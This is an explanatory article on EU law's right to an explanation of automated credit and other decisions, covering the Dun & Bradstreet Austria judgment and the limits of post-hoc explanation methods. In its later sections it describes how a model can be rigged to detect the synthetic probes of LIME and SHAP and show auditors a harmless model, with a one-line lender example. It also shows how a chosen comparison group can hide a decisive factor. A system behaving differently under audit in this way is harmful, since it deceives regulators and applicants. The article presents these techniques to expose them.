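# Explainability requirements for AI decisions in EU law: what scrutiny of the method would demand in practice

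## What EU law asks for, and what can be checked about a decision

Three European Union laws give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a computer system made about them or helped to make. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers important decisions in any field that are made without a human. A revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, covers applications for consumer loans. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, welfare and credit scoring. In each law, the explanation is meant to help a person notice a mistake, ask a human to look again, or complain to an authority. But many of these systems are statistical models whose workings even their developers cannot follow step by step, so it is unclear what a truthful explanation would contain or who could check it.

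### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose a person applies online for a €5,000 loan. The lender's system refuses within seconds, and a letter gives the reason as low income relative to existing loans. The applicant does not know that the file also contains a missed payment by someone else with the same name. The case raises three questions that people often confuse: whether the decision was right, what reasons the lender gave, and what actually produced the refusal. Each has its own answer and its own kind of evidence.

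Lenders usually check whether their decisions are right through outcome testing, which judges a system by its results over many cases. They compare predictions with what thousands of borrowers went on to do and count the errors, perhaps separately for men and women or for different age groups. This can show that a system refuses too many reliable people, or that its mistakes fall mainly on one group. It cannot find the stray missed payment, because one wrong file in ten thousand barely changes an average. It also cannot show whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because that person never receives the money.

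Finding the stray payment requires looking at how the system reached this result. Scrutiny of the method means examining the data, the features (inputs such as income or number of missed payments), their weights, the design choices behind them and the steps in a given case. It can also catch violations that an outcome test would miss. For example, the Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from judging creditworthiness on health data or on information from social networks. A model that used a person's social media contacts might predict defaults very well, and the forbidden data would then improve its score on an outcome test.

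Income and existing loans did enter the calculation, so the letter is not exactly false, but it omits that the applicant would have received the loan with a clean record. The letter is therefore low in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the result. Someone who believes it may spend a year paying off a loan in order to reapply. This is recourse, which means changing one's circumstances and accepting that the first decision was correct. This applicant needed contestation, which means arguing that the decision was wrong and that the lender should reverse it, and the letter gave no grounds for that argument. A faithful explanation would have exposed the error, though it would not have made the refusal any more correct.

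### How a scoring model turns a file into a refusal

A model is a formula or program that turns facts about a case into a score or a decision. To build a credit score, developers usually collect past loans whose outcomes they know, choose a general form for the formula, and have a computer search for the numbers that bring its predictions closest to those outcomes. These numbers are the model's parameters, and the search is called fitting or training. The parameter for missed payments, for example, comes out positive because people in the old loans who had missed payments defaulted more often, not because anyone told the computer that missed payments are a bad sign.

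A toy model with three features, and with invented numbers, shows the mechanics:

$$z = -2 - 0.5 \times \text{income} + 0.8 \times \text{missed payments} + 0.3 \times \text{open loans}$$

$$\text{risk of default} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Income is in thousands of euros per month, and the second line converts $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. The refused applicant earns €2,000 a month and has two open loans and one recorded missed payment, so $z = -2 - 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = -1.6$, which gives a risk of about 17%.

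To turn a risk of 17% into a decision, the lender needs a threshold above which it refuses, say 10%. Without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would fall to about 8%, which is low enough for approval. An income of €3,200 would also have been enough. But so would a threshold of 20%, with the same file and the same weights. In this example, managers set the threshold rather than deriving it from the old loans. They decide how much they are willing to lose on bad loans to win good customers, and an explanation of the refusal that covers only the weights leaves out that choice. If the model is accurate, about 83 in every 100 applicants with this score would repay. The lender knowingly refuses this mostly reliable group, so even proof that this applicant would have repaid would not show that the model had malfunctioned.

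With four parameters, anyone can redo the sum and see what decided the result. Such a model is interpretable, meaning it is simple enough for a person to trace each result by hand. A modest neural network with 50 features and two layers of 100 units each has 15,301 parameters. Every unit in the first layer adds up all 50 features with its own weights and, in a common design, passes the total on only if it is above zero. The second layer does the same with the 100 results of the first, and a final sum gives the score. In this network, a missed payment enters 100 different sums, and its effect in each depends on whether the other 49 features push the total above zero. It may therefore add nine percentage points of risk for one applicant and almost nothing for another.

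A rulebook line such as "refuse after two missed payments" has a meaning by itself, but none of the model's 15,301 numbers does, and none of them is "the weight of a missed payment". Someone who holds the file can recompute the applicant's score exactly and still have no reason to put in a letter. A model is opaque if a person cannot follow its path from features to result by reading it. Opacity is different from secrecy, because a lender can keep a four-parameter formula secret, and it could publish all 15,301 numbers without helping applicants understand their results.

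Lenders that use opaque models therefore rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. An attribution divides the credit or blame for the score among the features. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the features that would have changed the decision, such as the €3,200 income above. How faithfully these explanations describe the model has to be tested by experiment, because the methods that generate them do not guarantee faithfulness.

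### The three rights side by side

The oldest of the three rights applies only to decisions made without a human. Article 22 of the GDPR, which EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces from the official consolidated text, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the controller (the body that decides why and how to use the data) must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the controller must also provide, on request, meaningful information about the logic involved and the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Neither article contains the word "explanation",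 which appears only in a recital, part of the non-binding preamble. Lawyers argued for years over whether a right to an explanation existed, until the Court of Justice confirmed it in 2025 in a case about a refused phone contract.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer takes a real part in the decision, it falls outside Article 22, and the duty under Article 15(1)(h) becomes doubtful. Courts have had to work out how much human involvement is enough. The Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem for loans. When the European Commission proposed it, the Commission cited concerns about the transparency of credit assessments that use machine learning. In the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", so the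 right remains even if an employee approves or overrides the score.

The required content is also more definite than in the GDPR. The creditor owes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Recital 56 adds "the main variables", a phrase missing from the binding article, though courts can use it to interpret that article. The applicant may also express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision, though under the recital a review need not end in a loan. Two related duties help applicants who do not know what to ask. After a refusal, the creditor must tell the applicant that the assessment was automated and how to contest it. If the refusal rests on a credit database, the creditor must also disclose the result of the search, the details of the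 database and the categories of data it took into account. For the applicant with the stray missed payment, this last disclosure may be more useful than any account of the model's logic, because it identifies the database that contains the error.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies more widely but requires less. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer (the body using the system) takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lawyer Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is on the list. The deployer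 must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That wording does not mention the system's logic. An employer could perhaps try to satisfy it by writing that software ranked the candidates and a recruiter interviewed the top ten, without explaining why this candidate came eleventh.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
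|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The controller | The creditor | The deployer |
| Trigger | A decision based *solely* on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the *output* of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful |
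| What the person must receive | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
| Does it apply in early December 2026? | Yes | Yes, since 20 November 2026, through national law | Disputable: the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems have not |

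The directive leaves the GDPR intact, so a fully automated loan refusal can fall under both. Article 86, by contrast, applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), therefore treats Article 86 as giving way wherever the GDPR explanation applies. That leaves Article 86 to cover mostly decisions that are not solely automated, such as those a recruiter or welfare officer makes using a score.

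Member States had to pass laws carrying out the credit directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). A directive binds governments, and it applies to lenders only through those national laws. If a country is late, an applicant there generally cannot invoke Article 18(8) directly against a private bank.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read alone, it has applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. A deployer can argue that no system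 legally counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet cover any. Article 111 strengthens that argument because systems already on the market before that date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except those meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030. Someone refused a loan today is therefore better off relying on the other two laws.

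The GDPR's wording may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22. An early Council compromise appeared to drop the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own, as the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains. The Council's text would make it simpler for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive requests". This matters here because people obtain an explanation under Article 15 by making an access request.

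### What an applicant needs and what a regulator needs

These rights all belong to the affected person. The same laws also impose duties that help authorities supervise. In the credit directive, Article 18(8) entitles the applicant to an explanation, while Article 18(4) requires the creditor to establish and document its assessment procedures and to keep the information on which it based the assessment. Article 18(4) gives the applicant no right to see these records, but they matter when an authority inspects the creditor. The AI Act will likewise require technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems once its postponed rules apply.

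The applicant and the regulator need different information. The applicant needs a short account of one case: which facts the lender held, which of them decided the result, and where to dispute them. A regulator needs to know where the training data came from, how error rates differ between groups, who set the threshold and why, and what changed between versions of the model. The 15,301 parameters would be useless to the applicant, and the regulator would learn about only one case out of thousands from the refusal letter. But only the applicant can say that the missed payment belongs to somebody else, since documentation about the model would not reveal that error.

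BEUC proposes that people first request an explanation under Article 86 and then, if the answer suggests a breach, complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. It also wants the explanation to be full enough for a consumer to recognise missing human oversight or a failure to validate the system. That is a lot to expect from a letter, because one applicant's file doesn't show whether a lender tested its model on suitable data, and the lender could do little more than assert that it had. A more modest version seems workable, in which an explanation that looks odd gives grounds for a complaint and the authority, which can demand the documentation, does the checking. This requires Member States to have appointed an authority, and according to FPF, several had yet to do so after the amended timetable became law in July 2026.

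## A refused phone contract: the explanation owed to one person

Before the GDPR applied, legal scholars disagreed about whether it entitled people to an explanation of their own refusal or only to a general account of how the system works. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that it entitled people only to the general account. A lender can give that account before anyone applies, because it covers matters such as the types of data considered and the purpose of the score. An explanation of a specific decision covers one person's data, how that data was weighted and the resulting score, so it can only come after the decision. Recital 71 lists this specific kind of explanation as a safeguard, but Article 22(3) omits it from a nearly identical list.

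Wachter and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation of the decision, and the negotiators kept it only in the recital. They also did not think that the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", in Articles 13 to 15, filled the gap. In Articles 13 and 14, the phrase applies to notices that controllers give when they collect data, before there is a decision to explain. Wachter and colleagues read Article 15 as similarly limited.

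In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles replied later that year that the phrase itself creates the right, whatever one calls it. The information has to be meaningful to the person receiving it, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed to test this by whether the person can use the information, for example to contest the decision or work out whether there are grounds for a discrimination claim. They accepted that some technologies might fail the test, in which case nobody could lawfully use them for these decisions.

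### A good score and a refusal

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in Case C-203/22, arose from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend the contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

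D&B had told CK very little. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in it. That score showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation therefore did not seem to describe the calculation that had led to the refusal.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. The ruling became final, but D&B supplied nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city declined because it considered that D&B had done enough. CK then sued before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine exactly what D&B should hand over. The expert said CK should get at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which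 different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the other information.

The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg in February 2022. Before answering them, the Court decided a German case about the credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score can itself count as the automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. A credit agency can therefore owe the explanation even though another company turned the customer away.

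### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judges took the words "procedure" and "principles" partly from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, whose words for "logic" translate that way. But they relied mainly on the purpose of the right. A person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively respond to it or contest it, which is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. The Court cited Recital 71 in support but based the duty on Article 15(1)(h), which is binding. Wachter and colleagues had allowed that later case law might establish a right to explanation, though they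 thought it could do so through Article 22(3).

The Court held that a controller cannot comply by simply sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the computation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must explain the system even if it is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds "how they have been used". The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to show how far different data would have changed the result. The judgment permits this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, but does not require it.

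The Court also said that if D&B had never given CK the profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand it under her ordinary right of access to personal data. If that profile differed from the result D&B had shown her, D&B had to explain how it reached the one that led to the refusal, and even a clear account of another calculation would not be enough.

The Court accepted only part of the expert's list. CK was entitled to her own data but not to the formula as such, and the Court did not rule on the other items one by one. *Going beyond computer says no* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, fairly criticises the Court for leaving open what counts as meaningful information, and looks to technical standards for an answer.

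### A letter that would let someone object

A small points system shows what a compliant explanation could look like. The numbers are invented, with income in thousands of euros a month:

$$\text{points} = 10 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{years at address} - 15 \times \text{missed payments}$$

The lender approves anyone with at least 30 points. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month, has lived at the same address for two years and has one recorded missed payment gets 30 + 4 − 15 = 19, and the lender refuses. At least three changes to the file, each on its own, would have led to approval:

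| Change in the file | New total | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 34 | Dispute the record, if it is wrong |
| Income of €4,100 instead of €3,000 | 30 | Earn more and apply again |
| 7.5 years at the address instead of 2 | 30 | Wait five and a half years |

All three are true counterfactual explanations. But if the missed payment belongs to somebody else, only the first row helps the applicant contest the refusal, because it identifies the false entry and shows that correcting it is enough, with four points to spare. The other two rows offer recourse, which the applicant needs only if the missed payment is genuine. The lender cannot know which situation the applicant is in, so it should give both kinds of explanation.

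A lender that mentioned only income could point to the Court's remark about counterfactuals. It would probably still fall short, because the applicant would not learn that the system had used a missed payment. A safer letter might read like this:

> We used a computer calculation to refuse your loan application, and no employee took part in the decision. The calculation used three facts: your income of €3,000 a month, your two years at your current address, and one missed payment, which a phone company reported for June 2025. Your income added 30 points, your time at the address added 4, and the missed payment took away 15. Your total was 19 points, and we approve applications with 30 or more. Without the missed payment, you would have had 34 points and we would have approved the loan. With the missed payment, you would have needed an income of €4,100 a month. If any of these facts is wrong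 and you tell us, we will correct it. You can also give us your view, contest the refusal and ask an employee to look at your application again. If you disagree with our answer, you can complain to the data protection authority.

The letter in effect contains the whole formula, yet it is easy to follow because the model is interpretable. The passage about correction also matters, because the GDPR right to have wrong data rectified is separate and a corrected record does not by itself reverse an old refusal. The applicant needs to ask for the data to be corrected and for the refusal to be reconsidered. Someone in CK's position may have to write to two companies, since the credit agency can correct the score but only the phone operator can offer the contract.

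The Dutch data protection authority asks for similar content in its draft guidelines of 21 April 2026. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations would have to describe the process in general terms before deciding, and explain the individual decision on request. That explanation would cover the personal data used, the weight of each factor in the decision, intermediate steps such as scores, and the connection between the data and the outcome. The authority recommends a short overview of the person's rights and the most relevant data, with a second layer giving more detail. It also cites an Amsterdam court's finding that words such as "may" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation.

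The trade news site PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) gives the Dutch data protection authority's example of a bad letter, which tells the applicant he was rejected because he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The improved version is readable and names the loan amount as the most significant factor, but the applicant still cannot tell how much smaller a loan would have been acceptable. In a Finnish case from the same draft, a man asked why a system had rejected his loan application and discovered that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if Swedish had been his mother tongue. These counterfactuals would not help him reapply, but they gave him grounds to allege discrimination. A lender that offers only changes the applicant could realistically make would leave them out.

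Such a letter is much harder to write for an opaque model, in which a missed payment has no fixed effect on the result. Counterfactuals remain possible, but they have formal limits that matter when someone contests a decision. The Dutch draft goes further than the Court on this point. PPC Land reports that the authority knows of no technique that sufficiently explains the most opaque models, and that an organisation would have to establish whether it can meet its duties before using such a model. The text is not final. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and according to CPDP's workshop notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority planned to publish the guidance later in the year.

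### When the company claims a trade secret

D&B's trade-secret argument had support in Austrian law, which as a rule denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because authorities and courts have to weigh the interests case by case and a Member State cannot decide the outcome in advance. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data.

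Suppose the lender in the example regards its weights as secret. An authority could let it withhold the figure of 15 points but require it to disclose that the missed payment was decisive and that the applicant would otherwise have received the loan. The applicant would lose little, because they could still dispute the record. Withholding the figure would matter more to someone who admits the missed payment but thinks 15 points is too harsh a penalty, since that argument depends on the weight.

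The Dutch draft would apply a similar rule to companies that fear applicants will game the system. According to Hogan Lovells, the company would have to name the specific interest at stake rather than cite a general concern, explain as much as it can, and tell the person that the explanation is limited and why.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court that receives the secret material must verify that the company's explanation is accurate. In its answer, the Court of Justice mentioned only the weighing of interests. An authority that has the formula could recalculate the score, and the GDPR allows it to demand all the information it needs for its tasks, but the judgment does not require this check.

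### Finding a decision to explain

The ruling applies only to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, and one applicant has already had a favourable judgment overturned because of this limit. In April 2021 a man asked an Austrian credit agency for the data it held about him. Two years earlier, the agency had answered a mail-order company's query about his creditworthiness. A lower court held that he was entitled to an explanation because a poor score could lead such a company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment. It held that this possibility was not enough, and that the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about the man or how it had affected him.

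This is a defensible reading of the GDPR, because Article 15(1)(h) refers to decisions under Article 22. But it is harder on some people than on CK, who knew that the operator had refused her because of her credit assessment. A shopper who finds that a website does not offer payment by invoice may not realise that a decision was made, and the shop or the agency may hold the information that would reveal it. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues denied that the GDPR gave a right to explanation and warned that, even if it did, the right would cover only a narrow range of decisions. Their warning has held up better than their denial of the right.

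Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, examined cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU and found recurring questions about which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance it against other interests. They expect the AI Act's right to an explanation to raise the same questions. Some national courts addressed these questions before the EU Court of Justice did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted requests by Uber and Ola drivers for information about the companies' algorithms (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

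### Does the explanation help anyone contest a decision?

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, doubts that the judgment will much help people contest a decision. He argues that the GDPR gives them a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. The company writes the explanation and has an interest in choosing one that calms the applicant. Studies of procedural justice suggest that people value being informed and heard even if it does not affect the outcome, so a considerate letter may leave them satisfied with a wrong decision. Different methods can produce contradictory explanations of an opaque model, and outsiders can hardly judge whether any of them is right without technical information. Metikoš also expects companies to use the trade-secret procedure to delay, because the authorities that must weigh the competing interests are already overloaded.

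That summary overstates the law. The Court requires a company to explain what it *actually* applied, and it told D&B to account for the profile behind the refusal. A letter that describes a different calculation breaches the GDPR, however reassuring it is. The Court also held that a complex formula is not enough by itself, but a company may still attach one. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), also read the judgment strictly. Less than two weeks after the ruling, it told the trade association for financial service providers that a blanket description of the method would probably not suffice, that explanations must address the individual case, and that it could fine companies for failing to give them or to cooperate. The Munich lawyer Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, likewise concludes that the Court in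 principle put data protection ahead of trade secrets.

Metikoš's argument about proof is stronger. Suppose the lender in the example sent a false letter, in which missed payments do not count and each thousand euros of income earns only 5 points. The applicant would redo the sum, 5 × 3 + 2 × 2, and get 19, the score in the letter. One person's result cannot show which formula produced it. Checking the score of a second applicant, with an income of €4,000, one year at the address and no missed payments, would expose the lie, because the real formula gives 42 points and the false one 22. The Vienna expert's list of other scores would have allowed this kind of check. But those scores may be other people's personal data. If so, they go to the authority or court, which decides whether the applicant sees them.

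Someone therefore has to give the authority a reason to look. CK could point to a very good score followed by a refusal over €10 a month. Even so, more than five years passed between her final judgment in Austria and the Court of Justice's ruling. Only part of that delay was due to trade secrets. The city had also declined to enforce the judgment, and the Court had paused the case for SCHUFA. An applicant who gets a false but plausible letter has no such contradiction to show. Metikoš would like courts to read the AI Act's right to explanation as a requirement to use interpretable models for important decisions. That would make an honest letter much easier to write, but an authority would still have to check that the company runs the formula in the letter.

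## Tests of explanation methods: can they show that a decision was wrong?

LIME, Shapley values and Anchors are common methods for explaining an opaque model's decisions after the fact. All of them change the input features, record how the model's output changes and summarise the pattern, so they don't need access to the model's internal workings. Their summaries differ in ways that matter to someone who wants to prove a refusal wrong.

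### Three explanations of the same 19 points

The applicant with 19 points has an income of €3,000, two years at the address and one missed payment. This is a good test case because anyone can check each method against the lender's weights of 10, 2 and −15 and its 30-point threshold.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the model near one applicant with a simple weighted sum. It generates many made-up applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on each, and finds the weights that best reproduce the results, counting the most similar applicants most heavily. Those weights, which serve as the explanation, are 10, 2 and −15 for this lender. They match the lender's formula exactly because it is already a weighted sum.

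An opaque model is usually nonlinear, so the answer depends on how wide a range of cases around the applicant the program uses. Suppose a model gives 20, 31, 30, 29 and 40 points for monthly incomes of €2,000, €2,900, €3,000, €3,100 and €4,000, with everything else fixed. In a straight line fitted to the middle three cases, each extra €1,000 lowers the score by 10 points. In a line fitted to all five, it raises the score by 9.8. Both lines describe the model correctly over the range they cover.

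Shapley values divide the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group. The program starts from the group and swaps in the applicant's features one at a time. A feature's share is the change in the score when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

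Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is the set swapped in before feature $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the group's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

With the points formula, order makes no difference, and each share is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group average. Suppose the average applicant earns €3,500, has spent six years at one address and has 0.2 missed payments, which gives 44 points. The income share is 10 × (3 − 3.5) = −5, the address share is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8, and the missed-payment share is −15 × (1 − 0.2) = −12. The shares add up to −25, which is the difference between the applicant's 19 points and the average applicant's 44.

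When features act jointly, the points attributed to each depend on the order in which the program swaps them in. Suppose the lender deducts another 6 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years at their address, and the comparison applicant has neither. The program attributes the whole deduction to whichever feature it swaps in last, so each feature's average share is 3 points. But an applicant who proves that the missed payment was false gets all 6 points back. A Shapley share therefore does not measure how many points a correction would restore. Even without this joint deduction, the missed payment's share is −12, while deleting it adds 15 points.

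Anchors are short rules under which the decision almost always stays the same when everything else varies. To find one, the program tries out conditions from the applicant's file and keeps a set under which nearly all invented neighbours get the same decision. For this applicant, one such rule is "at least one missed payment and an income of at most €3,000". Everyone who fits it is refused unless they have lived at their address for seven and a half years or more. If 95% of the invented neighbours who fit the rule have lived at theirs for less time than that, the rule's precision is at least 95%. The rule shows what was enough for a refusal, but not that the missed payment belongs to somebody else.

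### Correct explanations that disagree

The Shapley calculation needs a comparison group, and the company usually picks it. The table shows the same refusal against three invented groups.

| Comparison group | Average income, years, missed payments | Average points | Income share | Address share | Missed payment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3.5, 6, 0.2 | 44 | −5 | −8 | −12 |
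| Recent movers | 2.5, 2, 0 | 29 | +5 | 0 | −15 |
| People with one missed payment | 4.5, 8, 1 | 46 | −15 | −12 | 0 |

All nine shares are correct, although the applicant's income counted against them in the comparison with all applicants and helped them in the comparison with recent movers. The bottom row is more troubling because a lender that compares the applicant only with other people who missed a payment can report, without falsifying any number, that the missed payment contributed nothing, even though the applicant would have had the loan without it.

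In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued against post-hoc explanations mainly because of this conflict of interest. They also called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires every AI decision to be explainable, and expected that the Court of Justice would have to settle what the GDPR demands. The Court did so in 2025, but its requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" does not specify which comparison group a company should use.

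A company can also rig its system to deceive an explanation method. LIME and SHAP both query a model with invented cases, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained a detector to tell the two apart. Their system sent real cases to a discriminatory model and invented cases to a harmless one, so the explanations largely described the harmless model. They demonstrated this on data about criminal defendants, crime rates and German loan applicants.

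The points lender could do a crude version of this with one line of code. Real applicants have a whole number of missed payments, but an explanation program may generate a made-up applicant with 0.7. The lender could apply the published formula whenever the number is a fraction, and use a secret rule that also counts the applicant's social media contacts whenever it is whole. LIME would then return the published 10, 2 and −15, and its output would not reveal that the contacts were used. An authority would have to compare real applicants' scores with the formula to catch this, as it would with a false letter.

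### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Suppose the company is honest and its explanation is accurate. Whether the applicant can then use it to overturn the refusal depends on what counts as a wrong decision, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give this a formal definition. Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would in fact repay and 0 if not. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of repayment among people with features $x$, and let $\tau$ be the probability the lender demands. Three decisions then need separating, where 1 means approval and 0 refusal:

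$$d^* = y \qquad\quad d(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The *normatively correct* decision, $d^*$, gives loans to exactly the people who would repay them. The *epistemically correct* decision, $d(x)$, is the right one given the features and the risk the lender has chosen to accept. The applicant actually receives $\hat d(\tilde x)$, which is based on the model's estimate $\hat p$ and the file $\tilde x$, either of which may contain errors.

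Most of a lender's refusals can be correct by one standard and wrong by the other. In the first loan example, the lender in effect required a 90% chance of repayment and refused a group in which 83 in 100 would have repaid. By these definitions, all 100 refusals are epistemically correct, but 83 of them are normatively wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues take the lender's aims and its threshold as given. Someone who thinks that the 90% threshold is too strict, or that the model discriminates, needs a different argument. They accept this restriction because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender can hardly reject an argument that relies only on its own standards.

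### Why the error may belong to someone else

Applicants who read an explanation usually test it against rules of thumb, such as that very similar people should get the same decision or that a higher income should not hurt an application. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such a rule may be right and ask what follows when an explanation conflicts with it.

A decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through yes-or-no questions, was trained on a public German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. It refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks. The nearest counterfactual was a request for 1,382 marks, which the tree would have approved. LIME gave a consistent result, with a positive weight of 0.0614 on the size of the loan. It seems absurd that asking for 38 marks more should turn a refusal into an approval.

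Yet this does not prove that the refusal was wrong. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision and receive different ones, exactly one of the decisions is an error. The error could equally be the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382. If it is the approval, the applicant has shown only that the lender would wrongly approve someone else. The general proof follows the same steps. If a counterfactual breaks a valid similarity rule, some decision near the applicant is epistemically wrong, but the counterfactual does not show which one.

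One of their counterexamples has a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, a true probability of repayment equal to $x$, and an approval threshold of 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the probability as $2x$ up to the midpoint and $2 - 2x$ beyond it. Someone at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while a neighbour at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. Both should have been refused, so only the neighbour's approval is a mistake.

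A conflict between LIME's slope and the true trend supports an even weaker conclusion, that the model is inaccurate. At $x = 0.6$, the model's estimate falls as $x$ rises, although the true probability rises, and LIME reports the falling slope perfectly. The model is inaccurate there, since it estimates 0.8 and the true probability is 0.6. But both numbers are above the threshold, so the decision to grant the loan was right. Even inferring that the model is inaccurate requires LIME's weighted sum to follow the model closely, which an applicant cannot check unless the company reports how well it fits.

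The argument about Anchors is less convincing. It uses rules that name a sufficient reason, such as "anyone with these savings should be accepted". If such a rule is correct and covers the applicant, the refusal itself was epistemically wrong, not just some nearby decision. In the counterexample, the rule covers values below 0.5 and the person's value is 0.55, so the rule doesn't apply to that person. But this does little to defend Anchors, because the valid rule and the refusal already prove the error without the anchor. In practice, such rules also have exceptions, since heavy debts can outweigh a high salary.

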